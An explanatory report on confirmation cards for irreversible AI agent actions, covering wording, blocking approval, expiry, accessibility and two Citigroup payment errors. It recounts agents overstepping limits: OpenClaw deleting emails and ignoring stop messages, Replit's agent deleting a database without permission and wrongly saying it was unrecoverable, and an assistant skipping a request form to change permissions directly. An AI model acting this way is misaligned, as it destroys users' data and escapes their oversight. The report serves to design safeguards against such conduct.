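# Confirmation dialogs for irreversible AI agent actions: wording, default choice, focus and expiry

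## What a confirmation card does and how to measure whether it works

A confirmation dialog is a window that interrupts a program before it carries out a command and asks the user whether to go ahead. Desktop software has long used such dialogs, typically before it deletes files. They are now also used when people hand whole tasks to AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with ordinary software that calls and runs external tools, so that some of the text the model produces turns into emails, payments or deleted files. A tool call is the exact instruction the agent sends to a tool, including values such as the recipient and the amount. A confirmation card is a dialog that shows a person a pending tool call and asks them to approve or refuse it.

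Suppose a small company owes the printing firm Norvik €1,840.00 for invoice 2071. An employee asks an AI agent with access to the company's mailbox and bank account to pay the invoice and let Norvik know. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, reads the amount and account number, drafts a short payment notice and picks a file to attach. So far nothing has left the company. The agent then issues two tool calls, one to instruct the bank to pay Norvik and one to email the notice with its attachment. The confirmation card should appear after the agent issues these calls and before they run.

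*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working version for scientific computing. Before an agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a job, the software can show the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. By default, the agent reads logs and edits files in the user's project folders without asking. A write anywhere else in the home directory always triggers a prompt, because it could change the agent's permission settings. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial products in May and June 2026, and four (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex) relied at least some of the time on frequent approval prompts. Such prompts protect the user only if the software holds the tool call until the user answers, which is called a blocking confirmation.

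### Which actions the user cannot take back

Deleting a file in Windows normally sends it to the Recycle Bin, where the user can recover it. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide written for Windows 7 and never updated, gives this as an example of a deletion that usually needs no dialog.

A permanent deletion is different, though how different depends on what somebody saved beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that deleting a database also destroys the information needed to reverse the deletion, and proposes building the tool so that it copies the tables immediately before deleting them. The person looking at a card often cannot know whether such a copy exists, and the agent may not know either, so the agent's word on whether an action is permanent is poor evidence. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission.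 According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent told him that the database could not be restored, but the data was recovered from saved checkpoints.

A backup cannot undo a sent email. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent acting must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to an outside firm fails the third requirement when it arrives, even if the sender can still delete the stored copy. Gmail's "undo send" works only because Gmail keeps the message in a buffer for 20 seconds before sending it, during which the user can cancel, as Packt's *Allow Users to Undo Destructive Actions* explains.

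The literature is less consistent on payments. *CoAgent* lists them with external mail among the operations that "admit no reverse at any cost". That seems too strong, since an honest printer can return €1,840.00. But the payer cannot make Norvik do so, and if the account number on the invoice belonged to a fraudster, there is nobody to ask for a refund. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, two of which fall between restorable and irreversible: actions that a further step can make good at a known, bounded cost, and actions whose recovery needs another person or an outside process. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible when a remedy exists but its cost is prohibitive.

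For card design, it is most useful to call an action irreversible if the user cannot undo its effect without outside help or unacceptable effort or expense. By this definition, the Norvik payment and email are irreversible, but moving the file to the Recycle Bin is not.

Sorting real tools by such a definition is harder than the four cases suggest. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them again with suggestions from an AI system. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest were stricter. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The same paper also reports tests of closing a browser tab with unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich editor, so a warning based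 only on the tool's name will sometimes be false.

### Why designers prefer undo, and where it runs out

Interface designers prefer undo to confirmation when they can offer it. Matuschak's *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* argues that well-designed software tries to make every action undoable instead of patching over destructive ones with "Are you sure?". A confirmation interrupts every user every time, including the great majority who meant what they did, while undo takes effort only from people who made a mistake. Undo is also better timed, because people tend to notice an error just after making it. UTHealth's usability guidelines add that reversible actions encourage people to learn by exploring. Microsoft objects to routine confirmations because users want the action they have just asked for, and they soon learn to dismiss the dialog without reading it.

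Undo also has limits, and all of them apply to agents. The user has to notice the mistake, as Microsoft concedes, and an agent may do much of its work out of sight. If the assistant pays the wrong account, the user may not find out until Norvik sends a reminder a month later. Restoring an old state can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone then edited a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in every trial. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit, but when both edits touched the same line, it stopped without changing the file.

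The third limit is the boundary of the user's own systems. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that work across several applications, observes that ordinary undo reverts a program's local memory but not effects that have already spread to other systems. The interface it describes marks completed irreversible steps as locked, so that the rollback button does not appear to undo more than it can. A 20-second hold on the Norvik email would help an employee who spots a wrong attachment at once, but not one who finds out the next day.

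For actions like these, asking the user beforehand is the main safeguard left. Cloudscape, the design system of Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends simple authorization for low-risk changes, additional confirmation for serious or irreversible ones, and a clear indication of which changes are permanent. Even a selective policy can produce a lot of cards. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy, which lets read-only and fully restorable actions through, to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. It would have produced 1,904 prompts, or about 1.6 per run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that people approve by reflex when there are too many prompts (habituation), while too few let irreversible damage through.

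### What changes when an agent asks

Established guidance on confirmation dialogs assumes that the user started the action being confirmed. Under Microsoft's definition, the dialog appears as the direct result of an action that the user initiated. *Confirmation & acknowledgement*, in Google's Material Design, refers to "the action they just took". Such a dialog can catch a slip, where the user did something they did not intend, because they still remember their intention and can compare the action with it. It is much less effective when the user acts on a mistaken belief. *User Interface Design & Implementation*, an MIT course reading, describes a scheduling page on which half the members of a group marked their busy hours as free. If the page had asked whether they were sure, they would presumably have said yes.

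A user who approves an agent's action is judging choices the agent made. When an employee asks an agent to settle an invoice, the agent chooses the account number, the wording and the attachment. The employee's request, made some minutes earlier, mentioned none of these, so the employee has no fresh intention to compare them with. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, added a confirmation step to an agent that schedules sales meetings because the agent might book the wrong person. The software shows the proposed schedule with the question "Are you sure?", but the user can catch the error only if they know who the right person is.

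The user may not have seen the earlier steps either. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports, based on a review of existing systems and a preliminary study, that agents typically run from start to finish and people inspect only the final result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a problem when the user is asked to approve an action. A request to send a file to an approved recipient can look harmless even if, several steps earlier, the agent built the file from data the user had said must never be sent out. For example, the attachment to the Norvik email could have an innocent name but contain other suppliers' bank details. AWS's guidance for agent builders lists showing reviewers only the proposed action as a common error that turns review into a formality.

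An agent can work for minutes or hours before it needs an answer, so the user may be busy with something else, such as writing a letter or taking a video call, when the card opens. Microsoft anticipated a milder form of this problem in dialogs from long-running tasks. It asked designers to name the original command in the title so that users could tell where the question came from.

### Two rates, and why one is not enough

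A card works if people refuse the wrong requests and approve the proper ones. Hossain and colleagues measure these separately. The unsafe approval rate is the share of wrong or harmful requests that people approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of proper requests that they approve. They report both rates because an interface that makes people refuse everything would reduce unsafe approvals to zero but also block every proper request.

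The obvious alternative is the overall approval rate, which any company can read off its logs. It is close to useless as a sign of care when wrong requests are rare. Take 1,000 requests of which 10 are wrong, or 1 in 100, and five imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Overall approval rate | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
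| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses 10 proper requests, approves all 10 wrong ones | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Refuses 7 of the wrong requests and 99 proper ones | 89.4% | 30% | 90% |

The overall rates of the perfect reviewer and the one who never reads differ by one percentage point. The fourth reviewer has the same overall rate as the perfect one but lets every bad request through. Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is little better as a measure, because approving everything scores 99%.

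The reviewer in the last row catches most bad requests but rejects about 14 legitimate ones for every bad one caught. When nearly all requests are legitimate, even a small drop in their approval rate blocks a lot of work.

An old Microsoft rule of thumb is to remove a confirmation if one answer is likely, say, 98% of the time, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. At 1 wrong request in 100, the Norvik card fails that test, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the time. But the rule is based only on how often the rare answer comes up and leaves out its value. If 1 in 100 payments of this size goes to the wrong place and is never recovered, the average loss is €18.40 per unchecked payment. A card that reliably caught those errors would be worth a good deal of an employee's reading time, but it would be worth nothing if people approved requests without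 reading them, so the unsafe approval rate has to be measured.

It is hard to tell from a company's logs whether a confirmation card works, because they record what people approved but not which requests were wrong. Also, if only 10 in 1,000 requests are wrong, one decision changes the share of wrong requests approved by ten percentage points. Researchers therefore write the wrong requests themselves and include many of them. Hossain and colleagues made half of all requests in their study malicious. They warn that real deployments will not look like this, and that habituation becomes the dominant risk when violations are rare. Rates from such experiments are better suited to comparing cards than to predicting how many bad payments a company will make.

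### The choices on the Norvik card

The card's designer still has several choices to make. The effect statement, which describes what will change, for whom and by how much, could give only the firm's name or add its account number. It could identify the attachment by its file name or describe its contents. The button could read "Approve" or "Pay €1,840.00". If the card has a checkbox for the attachment, it could start ticked or unticked. The Enter key could activate one of the buttons, but an employee who is typing when the card opens might then press it by accident. The card could require the employee to type the amount instead of pressing a button. It could also offer "don't ask again" for Norvik. The software needs a rule for how long the question stays open if the employee has gone home, and for how long an approval remains valid if the payment has not yet run.

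## An inbox deletion in 2026: making the agent wait, and letting requests expire

The choices on the card matter only if the agent cannot act without it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, wrote on X that she had told her agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs errands for people who give it access to their mail and calendar. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working.

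### What happened, and whose explanation it is

Willison (2026), a programmer who copied the post to his weblog, also described the accompanying screenshot. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and not do anything, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February not on a list of messages to keep. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which Yue told the agent that she could not stop it until she killed all its processes on the machine.

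According to the agent's reply, it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails without Yue's approval. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told an audience at Mobile World Congress in early March that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The agent's count does not support that claim. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover some of hers.

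Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches the limit, the agent's software condenses the earlier part, which developers call compaction. Yue wrote that the workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This may well be right, but nobody has confirmed it. News accounts, including one by Krebs on Security (2026), draw on her posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's reporter acknowledged that the story might not be real.

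When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. This is only weak evidence against the compaction theory, because her question repeated the instruction, and a language model can easily agree that it remembers something it has just read. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another theory, from a user who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, and had not yet figured out whether she had missed something.

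There is better evidence on why her messages did not stop the agent. PC Gamer found a reply on X explaining that the single word "stop" would have aborted its work, but her screenshots show only longer phrases. The next OpenClaw release, numbered 2026.2.24 for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of stop commands, and both match messages in her screenshot. The release notes do not mention her, but her post probably prompted the change. An emergency stop that depends on typing the right phrase is a poor substitute for a confirmation card that appears before the first deletion.

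### Telling the agent to ask, and making it wait

An instruction such as "confirm before acting" becomes part of the text the model reads. If the model then issues a deletion command, the software runs it. The protection fails if the instruction drops out of the text, if the model misjudges whether it applies, or if a hostile email causes the model to ignore it. In its apology to Yue, the agent wrote that it had saved her rule to its memory file as a "hard rule". The rule might then survive the next long session, but the protection would still depend on the model following it.

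A blocking confirmation puts ordinary software between the model and the tool. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with Yue's case to make this distinction. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of listing and calling tools. Yan's program sits between the agent and the tool server, checks every call against the user's rules, and forwards the call, blocks it or holds it for the user to decide. A held deletion doesn't reach the mailbox until somebody approves it, even if the model issues it twenty times.

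OpenClaw also has such a mechanism. Its *Exec approvals*, in the June 2026 version, covers commands that the agent wants to run on the user's computer. The commands in Yue's screenshot were labeled "Exec", so they appear to be this kind. Each would wait for an answer if the user had chosen to be asked about every command, but none would wait in what the documentation calls "YOLO mode". Yue did not say in her posts which setting she had in February, or whether the feature worked then as it did in June.

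Making one tool wait for approval is not enough if the agent can get the same result another way. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company dashboards. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and, within seconds, tried to change the permission directly. In the Norvik case, a confirmation card for the payment tool would achieve little if the agent could also open the bank's website in a browser where the employee was still logged in.

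Vuppala adds that a confirmation is useless if the agent can click its own approve button. Agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard may be able to do this. For higher-risk requests, he suggests requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

### The life of a request

Suppose the agent issues the tool call to pay Norvik, with the payee, the account number, the amount (€1,840.00) and the invoice number. The software intercepts the call before it reaches the bank and saves it as a pending request. In ai-tool-guard, a small software library for this purpose, the saved record has a random identifier, the tool's name, a copy of the values the model supplied, the creation time and a lifetime. It also has a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and values. If anyone later changes a digit of the account number, the software will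 compute a different hash and can detect the change.

The agent can keep working while the request is pending. OpenClaw immediately gives it an approval identifier, which it can use to match the eventual result to the request. The software then uses the saved record to draw the card. It should not rely on the agent's summary for the amount or the account number, because the summary can differ from the call by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated the agent.

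The request can now end in approval, refusal or expiry, and it should end only once. The card may still look active if the employee presses the approve button a second after the deadline, so the software that holds the record has to check the time itself and reject the late answer. If the card is open on both a laptop and a phone, an answer on one device has to close it on the other.

After approval, the software runs the saved call and ignores any newer version from the agent. OpenClaw does this with commands on remote machines. It reuses the stored plan, and the run fails as a mismatch if the agent has changed the command or working folder since the request. When an approved command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file, and it denies the run if the file changes before execution. The attachment to the Norvik email needs a similar check, because its contents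 could change while its name stays the same. The simplest solution is to save a copy of the attachment with the request and send that copy.

It is hard to guarantee that a payment goes through only once, because the connection may fail after the bank accepts the payment but before the software receives the bank's reply. If the software then tries again, Norvik is paid twice and receives €3,680.00. In Vuppala's design, the receiving system accepts a confirmed request only once, and an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. A payment tool needs the same arrangement with the bank, or the software has to check whether the first payment went through before it retries.

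### Who decides that a card is needed

Fixed rules are the most predictable option. A company can require a card for every payment and every email to an outside address, and test that the rule holds. Making the rules specific enough is difficult. OpenClaw lets users list commands that may run without a prompt. An entry that gives only the name of a mail program allows both a harmless search and a mass deletion, unless the user adds a pattern that restricts the rest of the command. Rules are also subject to the disagreements over labels that Sufi ran into when he rated tools for reversibility a second time.

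*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows how a crude rule can look better than it is. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. As a deliberate counterexample, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule matched the majority label of three human annotators in 69.1% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models tested. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one relevant feature, such as whether a file goes to the trash or is permanently deleted.

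The acting model could decide when to ask. OpenAI relied partly on this when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, saying it had trained the system to ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases. A model can take account of the whole conversation, but the ten models in *DelegationBench* went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most annotators would have stopped. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models, which is worrying for a tool that sends email.

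Those figures come from models judging a proposed action. Pochampally then gave the same models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and no proposed action. All ten stopped to ask less often than they had when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The human labels are rough, since the annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed, but the drop doesn't depend on them because it compares each model with itself.

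Three of the models also took tests in which a written policy determined the right answer, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Yue's instruction was explicit too, but her agent didn't follow it. The likely difference is that the policy was in the model's context in every test, while her instruction, if her account is correct, was no longer there when the agent started deleting.

A separate model with no task of its own to finish can review calls instead. Yan's program uses one to sort tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting, and the user's rules apply to the categories. On 100 tools it had not seen before, chosen to include difficult ones, the model agreed with human raters on the main action 90% of the time and on the complete set of actions 69% of the time. When the model has low confidence or fails to answer, the program sends the call to the user. But the model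 classifies each tool from its name, description and input format, not from the values in a particular call, so a deletion tool with a setting for "trash" or "permanent" gets the same label either way.

In December 2025 Google described a related safeguard for its agent in the Chrome browser, a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. Google also wrote that the agent would "try" to pause for permission, or hand over to the user, before purchases, payments and messages. That qualification is warranted, because a classifier that has to recognise a purchase on any website will sometimes miss one, whereas the system can hold every call to a dedicated payment tool.

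*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) separates approval of high-stakes actions from other reasons to interrupt the user. It describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a lead agent directs several others. In one example, the system books a shuttle for an employee and asks the employee to enter payment details and approve the booking. For requests for help, the lead agent follows a looser written instruction to turn to the user only for clarification or after other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues developed this instruction by trying out the system, since they had no data on the right moment to interrupt. The instruction seems reasonable for requests for help, but it could not prevent a mistaken payment, because an agent about to pay the wrong account sees no failure that would prompt it to ask.

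A fixed rule should set the minimum confirmation cards for irreversible actions, and models should only be able to add more. OpenClaw applies this principle to its prompts by letting an individual call be stricter than the user's settings, but not looser. Under such a rule, the Norvik payment and the email always get a card. A reviewing model might add one for an unusual file edit, but it could not skip the payment's card even if the invoice seemed genuine.

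### Two deadlines

A card that makes the agent wait for a person needs a rule for what happens if the person never answers. Cloudflare advises developers to set time-outs so that automated workflows do not wait indefinitely. Request expiry is the deadline for the person to answer. It is separate from approval expiry, which is the deadline for using an approval once the person has given it.

Request expiry and approval expiry guard against different accidents. If requests don't expire, an employee might come back from two weeks' holiday, find the Norvik card still open and approve it, unaware that a colleague has already paid the invoice by hand. If approvals don't expire, the employee might approve promptly while the bank's system is down, pay by hand because the invoice is due, and then see the agent's payment go through as well when the system recovers on Monday. Vuppala's design covers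 the second accident by making the agent's unused authority expire.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an application ask for a user's consent on a separate device, typically a phone. The server's first reply includes `expires_in`, the number of seconds the request stays open, and the application can propose a value through `requested_expiry`. If the time runs out, the application gets an `expired_token` error and must start again. If the user consents, the server issues an access token, whose lifetime also appears in a field named `expires_in`, so a developer could accidentally use the same value for both the request and the token. An access token can also normally be used more than once before it expires, so a payment tool has to enforce single use separately.

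The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google released in September 2025 for purchases by agents, ties expiry to the validity of the deal. A merchant signs a shopping cart to guarantee its contents and price until the time in `cart_expiry`. This limits both the request for approval and the approval itself, because once the offer lapses there is nothing left to approve or buy. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, while they are away, can sign a description of the purchase that is valid until the time in `intent_expiry`, which is a form of approval expiry. Neither field sets how long the confirmation card stays on the user's screen, so the designer still has to choose when it expires, which should never be later than `cart_expiry`.

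### Silence, changes and what the user sees next

An unanswered request should count as refused. The software cannot distinguish a person who considered the payment and had no objection from one who never saw the card. If silence counted as approval, a fraudulent request would be most likely to succeed while the person was asleep. Refusing by default delays a proper payment, which the agent can request again, while approving by default may send money that can't be recovered. OpenClaw denies a command by default if it needs approval and no approval screen is reachable. Users can change this setting so that OpenClaw approves the command instead, which defeats the purpose of the prompt for irreversible actions.

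When an invoice is due the same day, waiting for an answer can make the payment late. That is a reason to send the request to a colleague with authority to pay, or to remind the employee earlier, but the employee's silence is still not evidence of consent.

A changed value needs a new card even if the old approval has time left. If Norvik corrects the invoice to €1,940.00, the employee has approved only the old amount. A changed account number matters even more, because fraudsters often send a genuine-looking invoice with their own account on it. The new card should show the old and new values together so that the employee can see why approval is needed again. European payment law has a comparable rule for changes to the amount or the payee. Where a price changes constantly, as with airline tickets, the card can show a maximum price for approval, and the software then enforces it.

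Once a request has expired, the approve button should be replaced by a message telling the employee the outcome, such as "Not paid. This request expired on Wednesday at 16:40. No money has left the account." A button to ask again is useful if it creates a new request, with the invoice and account number checked again, instead of reviving the old one.

The agent also needs to be told the outcome. When a user denies a command, OpenClaw reports to the agent's main session that the command did not run, so that the agent stops waiting for a result. It makes sense for that report to distinguish a refusal from an expiry, because the agent might reasonably ask once more during working hours after an expiry but should not ask again after a refusal. If it can repeat the question without limit, someone will eventually approve the request just to stop being asked.

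### Time limits that people can meet

Short deadlines are hard on anyone who reads slowly, uses a screen reader or operates a computer with a single switch. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2, the main international standard for accessible web pages, address this in two places. Criterion 2.2.1, part of the basic conformance level, requires a page to let the user turn off each time limit beforehand, adjust it beforehand to at least ten times the default, or extend it. If the page relies on extensions, it must warn the user before time runs out, allow at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action such as pressing the space bar, and permit at least ten extensions.

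Requests in ai-tool-guard expire after five minutes by default. On a web page that relied on extensions, ten of them would keep a request open for 55 minutes in all. A designer who considers that dangerous should reconsider what the deadline is for. If the worry is that the facts will have changed, the software can check them again just before it pays, which protects the company better than hurrying the reader does.

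The criterion exempts time limits longer than 20 hours, limits for real-time events such as auctions, and limits that are essential because an extension would invalidate the activity. A merchant's ten-minute price hold might create an essential limit, but an invoice that has been in the mailbox for a week does not.

Criterion 2.2.6 belongs to the strictest level, which many organisations do not aim for. If inactivity could lose the user's data, it requires a warning of how long the user can be inactive, unless the page keeps the data for more than 20 hours. Little can be lost from a card with a single button, but an employee who has typed a corrected amount or a reason for refusal could lose that text. The software can prevent this by saving it.

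The approval deadline runs after people have answered and have nothing more to do, so the software can keep it short without hurrying them. A sensible design therefore combines a long request expiry with a short approval expiry.

A fixed expiry time such as "Open until Wednesday 16:40" is better than a running countdown because it stays correct without updating and does not rush the reader. If a countdown is unavoidable, the designer can give it the `timer` accessibility role, so that screen readers do not by default announce every change, and add a separate status message that warns the user once near the end. If that message is marked "polite", screen readers wait for the user to pause before reading it, and the keyboard focus stays where it was. Someone who has left the desk will not hear the warning, so a long-running request also needs a reminder by phone or email.

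### Expiry times for the Norvik requests

Suppose the agent issues both calls on Tuesday at 16:40, shortly before the employee leaves. The following limits are examples that suit a small office with an invoice that is not yet due. No experiment has tested them.

| Deadline | Illustrative limit | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the payment request | Wednesday 16:40, with a reminder at 15:40 | Counts as refused, and the employee sees that nothing was paid |
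| Using an approved payment | 10 minutes after approval | The approval lapses, and a new card shows freshly checked values |
| Answering the email request | Wednesday 16:40 | Counts as refused, and no notice goes out |
| Using an approved email | 1 hour after the bank accepts the payment | The approval lapses, and a new card shows the email again |

The employee has 24 hours to answer, which is over WCAG's 20-hour threshold, so the card needs no extension button. If the employee approves both requests on Wednesday at 9:05 and the bank's system is down until 9:12, the payment still runs under that approval, but if the system is down until 9:20, the payment needs a new card.

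The email has to wait for the payment, because it tells Norvik that the money is on its way. If the employee refuses the payment or lets the request expire, the software should cancel the email, even if the employee has already approved it. A request that opens on Friday at 16:40 would expire on Saturday, when the office is empty, so the company may prefer to count only working days and keep it open until Monday at 16:40.

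## Two Citigroup errors: warnings that did not state the effect

Even when the software makes an agent wait for approval, a person may still approve the wrong action. Staff at the American bank Citigroup did so twice, without any AI agent involved. In August 2020 the bank mistakenly sent about $894 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. In May 2022 a trader at its London-based subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. Both times the software required an employee to confirm, and the employee did. A court and two regulators later established in unusual detail what the employees saw and clicked.

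### How the Revlon money left the bank

Citibank, a Citigroup company, collected Revlon's payments on a $1.8 billion loan and passed them to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, five lenders were exchanging their shares of this loan for shares of a newer one, and Revlon had agreed to pay every lender the interest owed so far, about $7.8 million in total. The loan principal was not due until 2023.

The bank's loan software, Flexcube, made it awkward to send out only the interest. *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the February 2021 trial court decision from the Southern District of New York, explains that the easiest and perhaps only method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest left the bank.

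Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless an employee overrode that default. The bank's manual required staff to set three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the wash account. The employee entering the transaction set only PRINCIPAL. In a separate opinion from the later appeal, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, Judge Park (2022) described the fields as "cryptically named". That seems fair, since an employee who wants to divert the principal would expect the PRINCIPAL field to do it.

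Citibank required three people to review such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. One employee entered the transaction, a second checked it and a senior manager gave the final approval. All three believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough. The manager replied by email: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

The second employee then took the last steps in Flexcube, and a "stop sign" warning appeared on his screen. It read "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank", followed by a question about whether to continue. He clicked YES because he meant to send the interest out of the bank.

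At about nine the next morning, the same employee compared the previous day's expected and actual payments and found large discrepancies. Citibank had sent $893,944,008.52 of its own money to 315 lenders. The manager at first blamed the software and warned colleagues that the wash account did not work. Later that day he learned that his team had left two fields unset.

### Why three people and a stop sign did not catch it

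The stop sign warning was accurate, but it applied equally to the payment the employee intended and the one he was about to make, because both would send money out of the bank. The payments differed only in amount, by a factor of more than 100, and the warning did not state the amount.

After the payment, the first employee collected screenshots that listed $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". He saw nothing wrong, because he thought the bank had paid the principal into its own wash account. The screen did not show where the money had gone, and the stop sign had shown a destination but no amount, so someone who believed the principal was staying in the bank could read either one without noticing a contradiction.

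The number of warnings probably mattered less here, since the court describes a single stop sign. But most payments in Flexcube go to outside parties, so on many ordinary days staff presumably saw a notice that money would leave the bank.

Flexcube also had no effective limit to stop staff from sending out more than 100 times the interest, which was all Revlon had supplied. Capping payments to lenders at the amount received from the borrower would have blocked the transfer whatever anyone clicked.

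The staff contributed to the error by not following the manual. The employee set the field he meant to set, and two colleagues agreed with him. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) is therefore misleading when it calls the result a "fat finger" mistake, which usually means a typing slip. The reviews were not independent, because each email repeated the assumption that the principal was going to the wash account. A fourth reviewer who relied on the same emails would probably have approved the payment too. The manager also approved the payment before the software displayed its last warning, a stop sign, so he was approving his colleagues' description without having seen that warning.

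### Who kept the money

According to Choate (2022), a law firm, lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while others refused to return more than $500 million. Those who refused had good reason to keep the money, because investors considered Revlon close to bankruptcy and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

The law normally requires people to return money sent by mistake. New York makes an exception if the recipient was owed the money, did not cause the mistake by making a false statement, and had no notice of the mistake. The trial court applied this exception in 2021 and let the lenders keep the money. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the penny, and the judge thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect a bank like Citibank of such a mistake.

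The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) overturned that decision in September 2022. The court held that the exception did not apply, because the lenders were not entitled to repayment for another three years and had notice of the mistake. Loeb & Loeb (2022) explain that notice did not require the lenders to know about the error. It was enough that the facts available to them on the day should have prompted them to ask. The court sent the case back to the trial court, and the disputed money, frozen during the appeal, stayed frozen in the meantime.

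Citibank's payment was irreversible by the definition used for the Norvik payment, even though the bank won its appeal, because it could not recover the money without the lenders' cooperation or a court. Winning the appeal took two years of litigation. Lenders and banks have since added clauses on erroneous payments to standard loan agreements, which Vinson & Elkins say are also known as "Revlon Blocker" provisions. The clauses are meant to prevent a recipient from keeping a mistaken payment, but they bind only the parties who sign them. A company could agree on similar terms with Norvik, but those terms would not bind a fraudster who received the payment instead.

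### How $58 million became $444 billion

The second error happened on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, when a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. A tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system. PTE accepted either a value in dollars or a quantity of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

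Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader checked the order before sending it. One field on the screen normally multiplied the quantity by the index price to give the basket's value. That morning the price feed was missing, so the software used a price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, clicked Execute. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

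This was a serious design fault. The trader checked the value, as a careful person should, but the software could not calculate it without a price, so the field only repeated the trader's own input. The software should have left the field empty and shown a note that the price was missing.

### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56 PTE opened a window headed "Trade Limit Warning" with 711 messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all". Soft warnings could be overridden, while a hard block cancelled the order concerned. The 65 hard-block messages were mixed in with the soft ones (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list, which the software allowed.

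A trader who read all 711 lines would still not have seen the basket's total value. Most of the messages concerned individual shares. One warning covered the whole basket because its value exceeded $100 million, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the basket's total value. Even so, a single message about hundreds of millions of dollars of one share should have alarmed a trader who meant to sell $58 million across a whole index.

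The hard blocks then removed 58 orders worth $248 billion and let the other 291 continue. Without its largest orders, the basket no longer matched the index it was supposed to follow. It would have been safer to cancel the whole basket and ask the trader to start again.

A second window then appeared, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". Its table showed the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

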